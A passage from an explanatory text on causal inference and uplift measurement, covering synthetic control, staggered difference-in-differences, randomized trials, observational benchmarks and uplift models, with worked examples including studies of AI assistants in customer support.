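Σ<sub>k</sub> v<sub>k</sub>(X<sub>1k</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>X<sub>jk</sub>)².

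Each X<sub>k</sub> is a characteristic from before the intervention, such as income or an earlier value of the outcome, and v<sub>k</sub> sets how much that characteristic counts. Abadie and colleagues chose the v<sub>k</sub> that made the blend track the outcome most closely in the years before the intervention.

Abadie and colleagues applied this to Proposition 99, a tobacco control programme that California voters passed in November 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, paid for anti-smoking campaigns and prompted many local smoking bans, so the estimate measures their combined effect. The data were annual cigarette sales per person from 1970 to 2000. They excluded states that had large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own, which left 38 possible controls. The best blend was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut, with zero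 weight on every other state.

| Packs sold per person | California | Synthetic California | Average of 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

Cigarette sales in California and synthetic California diverged after 1988. From 1989 to 2000, actual sales averaged almost 20 packs per person per year, or about 25%, below the synthetic figure, and by 2000 the gap was about 26 packs.

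The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Abadie and colleagues quote figures showing that Californians smoked 22.5 packs a year fewer than the national average before the programme and 40.4 fewer ten years later. A simple difference-in-differences on those numbers gives a reduction of 17.9 packs. An earlier regression study, which also compared California with the rest of the country, put the reduction at about 14 packs by 1997, against 24 for the synthetic control. The national comparisons probably give smaller estimates partly because Massachusetts and other states had passed similar programmes, which lowered the national figure too.

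The two methods also differ in what they assume about unmeasured traits. Abadie and colleagues model a region's outcome without the intervention as

Y<sub>it</sub>(0) = δ<sub>t</sub> + θ<sub>t</sub>Z<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub>μ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>.

Here δ is a shock common to all regions, Z contains measured traits, μ contains unmeasured ones, and ε is noise. Difference-in-differences requires λ, the effect of the unmeasured traits, to be the same every year, while synthetic control lets it change. For instance, a state with a strong health culture might respond more and more to news about cancer. Synthetic control assumes that a blend of untreated regions can match a long history closely only if it also roughly matches the unmeasured traits. This assumption is much less convincing with three years of data than with California's 19.

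To see whether chance could explain the result, Abadie and colleagues ran placebo tests. They pretended that each of the 38 control states had passed the law in 1988, built a synthetic version of that state and measured the gap between the two. A large gap after 1988 means little if the synthetic state already fit poorly before then. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any control state in every year before the law, so no average of other states could reproduce its sales. Its mean squared error before 1988 was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided each state's error after 1988 by its error before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of all 39 states. If the law had been assigned to a state at random, the chance of picking the one with the highest ratio would be 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

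The 2.6% measures how unusual California's gap is. Because California did not get its law at random, another cause that affected only that state after 1988 could also explain the gap. Interference between states could bias the estimate too. If anti-smoking attitudes spread from California to Nevada, the estimate is too small, and if smugglers brought more untaxed cigarettes into California, it is too large. Abadie and colleagues judged that the smuggling would have had to be massive to explain the result.

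### Staggered introduction

Companies often introduce a tool team by team. That seems to offer plenty of comparisons, and for years the standard way to use them was a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Y<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + βD<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>.

Here α is a fixed level for each unit, λ is a common effect for each period, and D is 1 once the unit has the tool. The coefficient β is meant to be the average uplift. With one treated group, one untreated group and two periods, it equals the difference-in-differences estimate. If units get the tool at different dates, β can be far from the average uplift.

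Suppose two teams would each sell 10 units every month without a new tool. The tool adds 2 units in a team's first month with it and 8 in its second, when people have learned to use it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team (tool from month 2) | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Late team (tool from month 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The tool helped in all three team-months in which a team had it, by 4 on average, but the regression gives β = −1, the average of two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, the early team gained 2 more than the late team, which is correct. From month 2 to month 3, the late team gained 2 while the early team gained 6, so the estimated effect is −4. The second comparison uses the early team as a control even though that team already had the tool, so it subtracts the early team's continuing improvement from the late team's gain.

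Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, gives the general formula. Under parallel trends, β is a weighted average of the individual effects, with each weight proportional to what remains of D after removing the unit and period averages. Here the early team's effects get weights of 1 in month 2 and −½ in month 3, and the late team's effect gets ½. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) reports that negative weights tend to fall on late periods and early adopters, so the regression can undercount the long-run effects a company most wants to know about.

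The regression is reliable if effects stay constant over time, even if they differ between groups. According to the survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), this assumption is often implausible. If adoption dates are random, the standard estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects, as Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*.

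Newer estimators never use treated units as controls. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method takes each group of units that adopted at the same time and computes

(group's outcome now − its outcome just before adoption) − (change among units still untreated),

then averages the results with weights that can't be negative. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess instead fit the unit and period effects using only untreated observations, predict what each treated unit would have done, and subtract. Suppose a third team never gets the tool and stays at 10. Both methods then recover the true average of 4. The two-way regression improves to 2, because it now gives no weight at all to the early team's second month with the tool. Without the third team, neither newer method could estimate anything for month 3, since nobody would be left untreated.

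*Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), another survey, points out that these estimators still need parallel trends. It also partly defends the older regression, arguing that negative weights don't necessarily disqualify it when all the alternatives rest on approximations.

Economists now have a fairly clear idea of how often the choice matters in practice. Hull used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 papers. The sign of the estimate changed in 14.9% of comparisons with the Callaway and Sant'Anna approach and in 12.0% with the other approach. Much of that was noise. The sign changed and the difference was statistically significant in only 3.9% and 2.8% of comparisons, respectively. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 40% and 9% larger on average.

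Proserpio (2026) repeated the exercise for business research in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, and the results were worse. Signs changed in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons, but the comparisons came from fewer than 30 papers, and a single paper could noticeably shift some of the results.

### An AI assistant in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a well-known study, followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, during a large business software company's staggered rollout of a GPT-based assistant. The rollout took place mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Access spread slowly because the training sessions were small and the company had bought a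 limited number of licences. Managers chose when each agent was trained, and 1,636 agents in the data eventually had access.

Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 among those who never got it. But the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 beforehand, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap existed before they had access. Some of the remaining 0.5 was ordinary learning on the job, since agents who never had the assistant also improved from about 1.8 to 2.5 over their first eight to ten months. After adjusting for fixed differences between agents, calendar month and experience, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated an uplift of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%, which is also the headline figure in the version published in 2025.

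Their estimate came from a two-way fixed-effects regression, and they checked it with four newer estimators:

| Estimator | Extra problems resolved per hour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.71 |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 |

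Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as similar. All of them indicate that the assistant helped, but the estimates range from about 11% to 29% of the average before access, and all four newer ones fall outside the interval around the original. The evidence for a gain is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gain is 15%.

The company had also run a small randomized pilot in August 2020 with about 50 agents. The researchers couldn't identify the agents in its control group, so they compared the 22 treated agents with other colleagues who didn't yet have access. They estimated a gain of 0.20 problems resolved an hour, but this comparison lacked the main advantage of a randomized trial.

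Gains varied widely around the average, depending on skill. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36% in speed of resolution, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and their quality fell slightly. Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that the strongest third also kept improving after getting access, when it would have pulled them down.

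Later studies of call centres and chat support also found gains, though their size varied. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues (2025) studied another staggered rollout, this time of an AI tool whose feedback guided the training of call-centre agents at a financial services company. Calls became 10% shorter, with larger effects for newer staff.

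*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at Alibaba that gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 agents with under a year's experience for four weeks in early 2024. Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, but their whole chats were only 1.1% shorter, compared with 8.5% in the earlier study. The difference is weak evidence on whether the earlier study's staggered design was biased, because Alibaba's chats lasted about eight minutes instead of 40 and its assistant worked only in the opening stage. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem.

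The fifth of Alibaba's agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings gained 0.81 points on a five-point scale. The top-rated fifth lost 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues suspect the assistant disrupted how the best agents handled several chats at once, since those agents spent longer away from each conversation when they used it.

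## Randomized control groups

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance. The people who don't receive it form the control arm, whose outcomes serve as the baseline.

### What random assignment does

If a coin toss decides who gets a bonus, strong sellers are no more likely to get it than weak ones. The two arms therefore have the same expected outcome without treatment:

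E[Y(0) | T = 1] = E[Y(0) | T = 0].

Random assignment gives the treated and control groups the same expected untreated outcome, Y(0), so the expected selection bias is zero. It also gives them the same expected treated outcome, Y(1), so the average effect on the treated equals, in expectation, the average effect on everyone in the trial.

In the earlier sales example, A, B, C and D would sell 10, 8, 5 and 3 units without a bonus and 12, 9, 8 and 5 with one, an average gain of 2. If the firm picks two of them at random for the bonus, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely.

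| Bonus goes to | Average with bonus | Average without | Difference | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 5 |
| A and C | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| A and D | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 0 |
| B and C | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 0 |
| B and D | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| C and D | 6.5 | 9 | −2.5 | −5 |

The six differences average exactly 2, and the selection biases average zero. But the firm runs the experiment only once, and in four of the six cases it gets the wrong answer because one arm happens to have the better sellers. In two cases it would conclude that the bonus reduces sales. Imbalances this large are rare with hundreds of people, but still possible.

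Stratification reduces the problem. If the firm knows from past sales that A and B are its strongest sellers, it can toss one coin to choose between A and B and another to choose between C and D. This rules out the first and last rows of the table. The remaining four differences still average 2, but range from −0.5 to 4.5 instead of from −2.5 to 6.5. Stratification guarantees balance only on traits the firm has measured, so the firm still relies on chance to balance the others.

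### Standard errors and sample size

The usual estimate from a randomized trial is the difference in means, the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm. Its standard error describes how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers could repeat the trial:

SE = √(s<sub>T</sub>² ÷ n<sub>T</sub> + s<sub>C</sub>² ÷ n<sub>C</sub>).

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcome in each arm and n is the number of people in each arm. In a large trial, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many people.

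For an outcome that is either success or failure, s² is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Researchers can then work out in advance how many people each arm needs:

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)².

The first z is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

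| Success rate without → with treatment | Calculation | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 40% | 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04 | 79 |
| 5% → 10% | 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 | 432 |
| 0.5% → 1% | 7.85 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025 | about 4,670 |

All three are doublings of the success rate, but the number of people needed is roughly inversely proportional to the baseline rate. A trial with 79 people per arm would have only about a 22% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, so a null result would be weak evidence that the treatment does nothing. This matters for laboratory trials of novices, such as one eight-week biology trial, because few novices may succeed with or without a model.

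The formula is an approximation. A common variant gives 82 and 435 for the first two rows, and both versions become unreliable when an arm is likely to have only a few successes.

### Non-compliance and dropout

People don't always take the treatment researchers assign them. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer's two-week campaign on Facebook. Facebook randomly made 70% of the experiment's 25.5 million users eligible for the retailer's ads. Only 37% of the eligible users saw one, partly because some never opened Facebook during the campaign. Whenever a user in the control group would have seen the retailer's ad, Facebook showed the runner-up in the ad auction instead, which is what the user would have seen if the campaign hadn't existed.

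The purchase rate was 0.045% among eligible users and 0.033% in the control group. Gordon and colleagues multiplied all rates by an undisclosed constant for confidentiality, which doesn't affect the ratios. The difference of 0.012 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares people by the arm they were assigned to, regardless of what they did afterward. This comparison keeps the two arms comparable, but it measures the effect of being eligible for the ads, and most eligible users saw none.

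A per-protocol analysis keeps only people who followed their assignment. Here it would compare the eligible users who saw an ad, 0.079% of whom bought something, with the control group. The difference is 0.046 percentage points, almost four times as large. But this comparison reintroduces selection bias, because Facebook tends to show ads to people who are likely to buy, while the control group also contains people who would never have seen the ads.

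There is a way to estimate the effect on those who saw the ads without giving up the randomization. The ads can't have affected users who didn't see them, so the whole intention-to-treat effect must come from the 37% who did. In general,

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share treated in treatment arm − share treated in control arm).

Compliers are people who take the treatment if researchers assign them to it and don't otherwise. For the retailer, the formula gives 0.012 ÷ 0.37, or 0.033 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. Without the ads, the users who saw them would therefore have bought at a rate of 0.046%, so the ads raised their purchases by 73%, with an interval from 49% to 103%.

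The formula also works if some of the control arm gets the treatment, as when people in an AI trial use a chatbot despite being assigned not to. If 80% of the treatment arm and 10% of the control arm use the model, an intention-to-treat effect of 7 points implies an effect of 10 points on compliers. This assumes that nobody would use the model only if assigned to the control arm, and that assignment affects results only through use of the model. The second assumption fails if people try less hard because they are disappointed not to get the model.

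Dropout is harder to correct. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people get a chatbot and another 100 don't. In the chatbot arm, 30 people succeed and 10 drop out, while in the control arm, 20 succeed and 20 drop out. Counting the dropouts as failures gives an uplift of 10 points, and leaving them out gives about 8. But if all the control dropouts would have succeeded and all the chatbot dropouts would have failed, the true uplift is −10 points. In the opposite case it is +20. People who leave because they are stuck probably would have failed, so 10 points may well be the best estimate, but randomization can't support that judgement about the dropouts.

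### Crossover designs

In a crossover trial, each participant works both with and without the treatment, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes the lasting differences between them, so the trial needs fewer participants. If N people take part, scores have variance σ², and each person's two scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ N, compared with 4σ² ÷ N if the same people are split into two equal arms. With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs a fifth as many people for the same precision.

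The weakness of the design is carry-over, in which the first round affects results in the second. Suppose people score 50 on a task without a model. The model adds 10 points, and practice adds 5 in the second round. People who start with the model also remember some of what they learned from it, which adds 6 points when they work alone in the second round.

| Order | First round | Second round | Score with model minus score without |
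|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 60 | 61 | −1 |
| Model second | 50 | 65 | 15 |

The average difference is 7, although the model's true effect is 10. The gain from practice cancels out because half the people use the model first and half use it second, but the carry-over lowers the estimate by half its size.

Drug researchers can leave a gap between rounds until the first drug has left the body, but waiting doesn't reliably make people forget a technique. Giving them a different second task helps if little of what they learned applies to it. An analyst can also compare only the first rounds, which correctly gives 60 − 50 = 10, but this turns the crossover into an ordinary two-arm trial and loses the extra precision.

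### A sales bonus in 193 bakeries

In *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2015) tested a team bonus at a German bakery chain that was losing customers to discount supermarkets. The chain had 193 shops and about 1,300 employees, and its sales staff previously earned fixed wages. From April to June 2014, teams in the treatment shops shared €100 for each month in which they met their existing sales target. The bonus rose by €50 for each percentage point above the target, up to €300.

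The researchers ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired neighbours in the ranking and randomly chose one shop from each pair for treatment. The one shop left over also went to treatment, making 97 treatment shops and 96 controls. They had calculated that 70 shops per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting a 3% effect. They also called district managers every two weeks to check whether staff in the control shops had heard about the bonus. They found that staff seldom asked about it.

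| Average monthly sales per shop | January 2012 to March 2014 | April to June 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus shops | €28,194 | €26,995 | −€1,199 |
| Control shops | €27,453 | €25,376 | −€2,077 |

Sales in the bonus shops fell by 4%, but the control shops show that they would have fallen further without the bonus. Comparing the two groups only during the bonus period gives a gain of €1,619, but the bonus shops were already €741 ahead. One unusually large shop, with sales of about €118,000 a month, had landed in the bonus group by chance. Subtracting the initial gap leaves a gain of €878. Friebel and colleagues' main regression, which adjusts for starting differences, estimates the gain at 3.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%.

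The control shops met their targets 44.8% of the time with no bonus, compared with 49.1% for the bonus shops, so most of the bonuses probably went to teams that would have met the target anyway. The scheme was still profitable. Friebel and colleagues estimate that each euro paid in bonuses produced €3.80 of extra sales and €2.10 of operating profit. Almost all the gain came from serving more customers, probably because staff worked faster and queues were shorter.

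After the trial, the chain extended the bonus to every shop, and the two groups' sales converged. This would happen if the bonus had a lasting effect, but also if the bonus shops had been taking customers from nearby control shops, because they would lose that advantage once every shop had a bonus.

The result also may not transfer to other workplaces, or even to every shop in the chain. The estimated gain was 5.5% in big towns, 3.8% in midsize towns and zero in villages. In two experiments at another retail chain, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2020) found that sales-based pay for district and store managers had negligible effects on average, with gains only in stores whose staff had little job experience. In a trial in 224 stores, reported in *Talking about Performance or Paying for it?* (Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2021), performance pay for managers did not significantly increase profit,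 while regular conversations about performance raised it by about 7%. Even when a randomized trial shows that a bonus worked in one chain, a manager elsewhere has to judge whether the staff, the customers and the bonus are similar enough for the result to apply.

### How far other baselines miss

Researchers can use a randomized trial to test other methods of estimating uplift. They set aside its control group, construct a baseline another way, and compare the resulting estimate with the trial's.

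In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde compared experimental and nonexperimental estimates of the effect of a US programme that gave up to 12 months of training and work experience to people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and high school dropouts. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews his study and the research that followed. In the experiment, the programme raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. Men in the surveys had earned an average of $14,000 in one and $19,000 in the other in 1975, compared with $3,000 for men in the programme. His regression estimates with these baselines varied widely and often suggested that the training had greatly reduced earnings. Standard checks of how well each model fitted the data did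 little to show which estimates to trust.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results using propensity scores. They studied a subset of the men for whom they also had earnings from 1974, and in this group the experimental effect was $1,794. Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with ten modern methods. With the first survey as the baseline, a raw comparison gave −$8,497, but several of the methods came close to the experimental figure. With the second survey, after Imbens and Xu removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the experimental benchmark for the remaining men was $306, while all the survey-based estimates were negative. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

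Even the successful estimates may be partly due to luck. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test by estimating the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect is zero, and the experimental data gave an estimate close to that. Every method that used the survey baselines gave a large negative estimate, which suggests that the groups still differed in ways the data didn't capture. Errors for different kinds of people can also cancel out in the average. With the first survey, one method closely matched the experimental average, but its estimates for men with particular characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data.

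Advertising allows the same test with far more data. Gordon and colleagues studied 15 Facebook experiments from 2015. For each one, they ignored the control group and compared eligible users who saw the ads with eligible users who didn't, adjusting for demographics, past activity and other data. In the retailer's campaign, the unadjusted rates of 0.079% and 0.025% imply a lift of 216%, about three times the true 73%. (The manuscript gives 316%, which appears to be the ratio of the two rates instead of the increase.) With the richest data, one method estimated 74%.

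The estimates were much worse for other campaigns. In half of the 14 experiments that measured purchases, they were off by more than a factor of three whichever method Gordon and colleagues used. One campaign had a true lift of about 2.4%, and the closest estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of eligible users had seen that campaign's ads, so Facebook's targeting could concentrate on the people most likely to buy. Not all the errors were overestimates. For one campaign with a small positive effect, most methods estimated a negative effect.

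A larger study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), tested whether more data and machine learning would solve the problem. It used 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The study tried propensity score matching and double machine learning. Double machine learning predicts who will see an ad and who will buy, then measures how the errors in the two predictions are related.

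| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, but for purchases its median estimate was still almost five times the experimental one. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook runs a new auction each time an ad space opens, and it doesn't keep all the information that decided the result. Estimates were more accurate for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

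Advertising is probably an unusually hard case, because algorithms target people who are about to buy. Non-randomized methods can work well when researchers understand how people came to be treated and have a long record of the outcome before treatment. Imbens and Xu give the example of a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, used to study how prize size affects later earnings. Winners of different prizes weren't perfectly comparable, partly because some had bought more tickets, but the data included six years of earnings before the win. The data easily passed the placebo tests, which makes the estimates credible, though there was no separate experiment to check them against, and the lottery had already assigned prizes largely at random.

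The contrast with Facebook suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Six earlier measurements of the same outcome may be more useful than thousands of facts about a user's interests. The equivalent for a study of chatbot users would be several earlier scores on similar tasks done without a chatbot, but few people who choose to use one will have such scores.

### When a million people per arm is too few

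Randomized trials can still produce estimates too imprecise to use. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments that cost $2.8 million in total, most of which reached hundreds of thousands of people or more. Estimates are imprecise even at this scale because most people buy nothing from a given shop in a given fortnight, while a few spend a lot.

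In their typical retail campaign, the average customer spends $7 and the standard deviation is $75. The ads cost 14 cents per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so a 25% return on the ads requires 35 cents of extra sales per person. With a million people in each arm, the standard error is

75 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 0.106,

or about 11 cents. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 14 to 56 cents of extra sales, which corresponds to a return between roughly −49% and +99%. The retailer would know that the ads had some effect, but it wouldn't know whether they had made or lost money.

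Switching to non-randomized data would not help. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra customer brings in $30 of profit, it breaks even by winning over one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see the ad were one percentage point more likely to buy anyway, the selection bias would be 60 times that effect. A bigger sample would narrow the interval around the biased estimate but would not reduce the bias.

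Lewis and Rao judged that 10 of the 25 experiments were powerful enough to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

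## Estimating who responds: uplift models for individuals and subgroups

Even a precise estimate of an average effect can hide opposite effects on different people. Radcliffe and Surry's *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* describes a mobile phone company whose retention campaign raised the share of customers who left from 9% to 10%. The campaign persuaded some customers to stay but drove others away. When the company targeted only the 30% of customers who seemed most likely to respond well, the overall share who left fell below 8% and campaign spending fell by 70%.

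The company picked that 30% with an uplift model, which uses people's traits to predict how much an intervention will change what they do. Radcliffe and Surry worked for firms with a commercial interest in such models, so their examples are probably more successful than most.

### Four types of customer

Marketers sort customers into four types according to what each would do with and without an offer.

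| Type | Buys with the offer? | Buys without it? | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | yes | no | one extra sale |
| Sure thing | yes | yes | none |
| Lost cause | no | no | none |
| Sleeping dog | no | yes | one lost sale |

Nobody can observe a customer's type, because it depends on both potential outcomes. A customer who gets the offer and buys could be a persuadable or a sure thing, and one who buys without the offer could be a sure thing or a sleeping dog. Chickering and Heckerman (2013), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Targeted Advertising*, point out that an experiment can estimate only the share who buy with the offer, which is persuadables plus sure things, and the share who buy without it, which is sure things plus sleeping dogs.

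Suppose 12% of customers buy with the offer and 10% buy without it. The average effect is 2 percentage points, but very different mixes of customers could produce it.

| | If the offer puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | 2% | 12% |
| Sure things | 10% | 0% |
| Sleeping dogs | 0% | 10% |
| Lost causes | 88% | 78% |

A larger experiment would measure the 12% and the 10% more precisely, but it still couldn't show which column is closer to the truth.

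The two sums are often enough to decide whom to contact. In Chickering and Heckerman's example, a subscription earns $10 at full price and $8 at the discount offered in a letter, and each letter costs 50 cents. In a group where 40% subscribe with the letter and 20% without it, the average gain per letter is 8 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.2 − 0.5 = $0.70. If only 25% subscribed with the letter, it would still bring in extra subscribers, but the company would lose an average of 50 cents per letter.

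### Why likely buyers are the wrong target

Many companies use a "response model", which predicts how likely a customer is to buy after receiving an offer. Analysts fit it to treated customers only, so it gives high scores to sure things as well as persuadables.

Radcliffe and Surry report that US Bank made a profit by mailing a promotion to its whole customer base. Mailing only the top 30% from a response model produced almost no extra sales, because those customers would have bought anyway. An uplift model found a different 30% who accounted for 90% of the extra sales from mailing everyone. Stochastic Solutions' *Generating Incremental Sales* gives slightly different figures for what appears to be the same campaign. About 1.1% of customers bought with the mailing and 0.9% without it. If the mailing put nobody off, roughly four in five of the mailed customers who bought would have done so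 without it.

Targeting the people least likely to act on their own can fail too. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied a field experiment that tested reminders to renew financial aid applications on over 53,000 college students. In one year, the reminders raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. Targeting students with a low predicted chance of filing was detrimental, and targeting those with an intermediate chance worked best. They estimated that reminding the best-chosen half of students would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with the 50% expected from a random half.

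### The conditional average treatment effect

Uplift models estimate the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, which is the average effect among people who share certain traits:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

X stands for traits measured before the intervention, such as age, past purchases or, in an AI trial, whether someone is a novice or an expert. In a randomized trial, τ(x) equals the difference in expected outcomes between treated and untreated people with traits x. This CATE is still an average, so a group with a CATE of zero could contain equal numbers of persuadables and sleeping dogs.

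An analyst who groups people by only one or two traits can compare the two arms directly within each group. With 20 traits, hardly anyone matches anyone else on all of them, so the analyst needs a model that combines information from similar people. As with matching, the data must include both treated and untreated people of each kind, and assignment to treatment must be random or depend only on measured traits.

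### The two-model method

The simplest approach has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from people's traits, using only the treatment arm.
2. Fit another model using only the control arm.
3. For each new person, make a prediction with each model and subtract the control prediction from the treatment prediction.

Any standard prediction software can fit the two models, but small errors in their predictions can be large compared with the uplift. Suppose the true purchase rates are 1.1% in the treatment arm and 1.0% in the control arm. If one model predicts 1.2% for the treatment arm and the other predicts 1.0% correctly for the control arm, an error of 0.1 percentage points doubles the estimated uplift.

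The two models can also miss the traits that predict uplift. Radcliffe and Surry simulated 64,000 people with two traits, x and y, each between 0 and 99. The outcome without treatment depended only on x and averaged x ÷ 2. Treatment added 3 + y ÷ 20 on average, so the uplift depended only on y. They fitted one decision tree to each arm, and both trees used x and ignored y, because x explained far more of the variation in outcomes. The difference between the trees' predictions was only noise. On a scale where 0% is no better than choosing people at random, the pair of trees scored 8% and a single tree that modelled uplift directly scored 26%. Two linear regressions that kept both traits scored 19%, so the two-model method's success depends partly on which models the analyst uses.

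Machine-learning researchers call the two-model method a T-learner. An S-learner fits one model to everybody, with treatment as one of the inputs, and compares its predictions with treatment switched on and off. It tends to shrink estimated effects towards zero. An X-learner uses each arm's model to predict the missing outcomes of people in the other arm, then fits new models to the differences between observed and predicted outcomes.

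### Transforming the outcome

Another method turns the problem into a single prediction task. Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016), in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, describe the version for a yes-or-no outcome when half the people receive the treatment. The analyst creates a new variable, Z, which equals 1 for treated people who buy and for untreated people who don't, and 0 for everyone else. Any standard classifier can then estimate the probability that Z = 1, and

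τ(x) = 2 × P(Z = 1 | X = x) − 1.

To see why, write p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> for the purchase rates with and without treatment among people with traits x. Half of these people are treated, so the probability that Z = 1 is ½p<sub>1</sub> + ½(1 − p<sub>0</sub>), or ½ + ½(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>). Doubling this probability and subtracting 1 gives p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>. With rates of 12% and 10%, for example, the probability is 0.51 and the formula gives 0.02.

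For other treatment shares and for outcomes such as spending, the analyst replaces each person's outcome Y with

Y* = Y × (T − e(x)) ÷ [e(x)(1 − e(x))],

where e(x) is again the propensity score. The average of Y* among people with traits x is τ(x), but individual values are very noisy. If 85% of people receive the treatment, a treated buyer counts as 1.18 and an untreated buyer as −6.67, so a handful of purchases in the control arm can change the estimate a lot.

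Dividing by a probability close to 0 or 1 makes this much worse, especially if the analyst has to estimate the probability. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) compared 12 methods, including the DR-learner, a more elaborate method related to this one. On small datasets with average outcomes between 2 and 41, the DR-learner's typical error in the estimated effects reached 153,013 in one test.

### Uplift trees and causal forests

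An uplift tree looks for groups that respond differently. The algorithm tries many ways of dividing people in two, such as under and over 40, and calculates the uplift on each side by subtracting the control arm's average from the treatment arm's. It keeps the best division and repeats the process within each side. The final groups are called leaves, and a new person's predicted uplift is that of the leaf they fall into.

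Choosing the division with the largest gap in uplift tends to pick out tiny groups with extreme results. Radcliffe and Surry instead choose the division with the largest value of

t² = (U<sub>R</sub> − U<sub>L</sub>)² ÷ [s² × (1/N<sub>TR</sub> + 1/N<sub>TL</sub> + 1/N<sub>CR</sub> + 1/N<sub>CL</sub>)].

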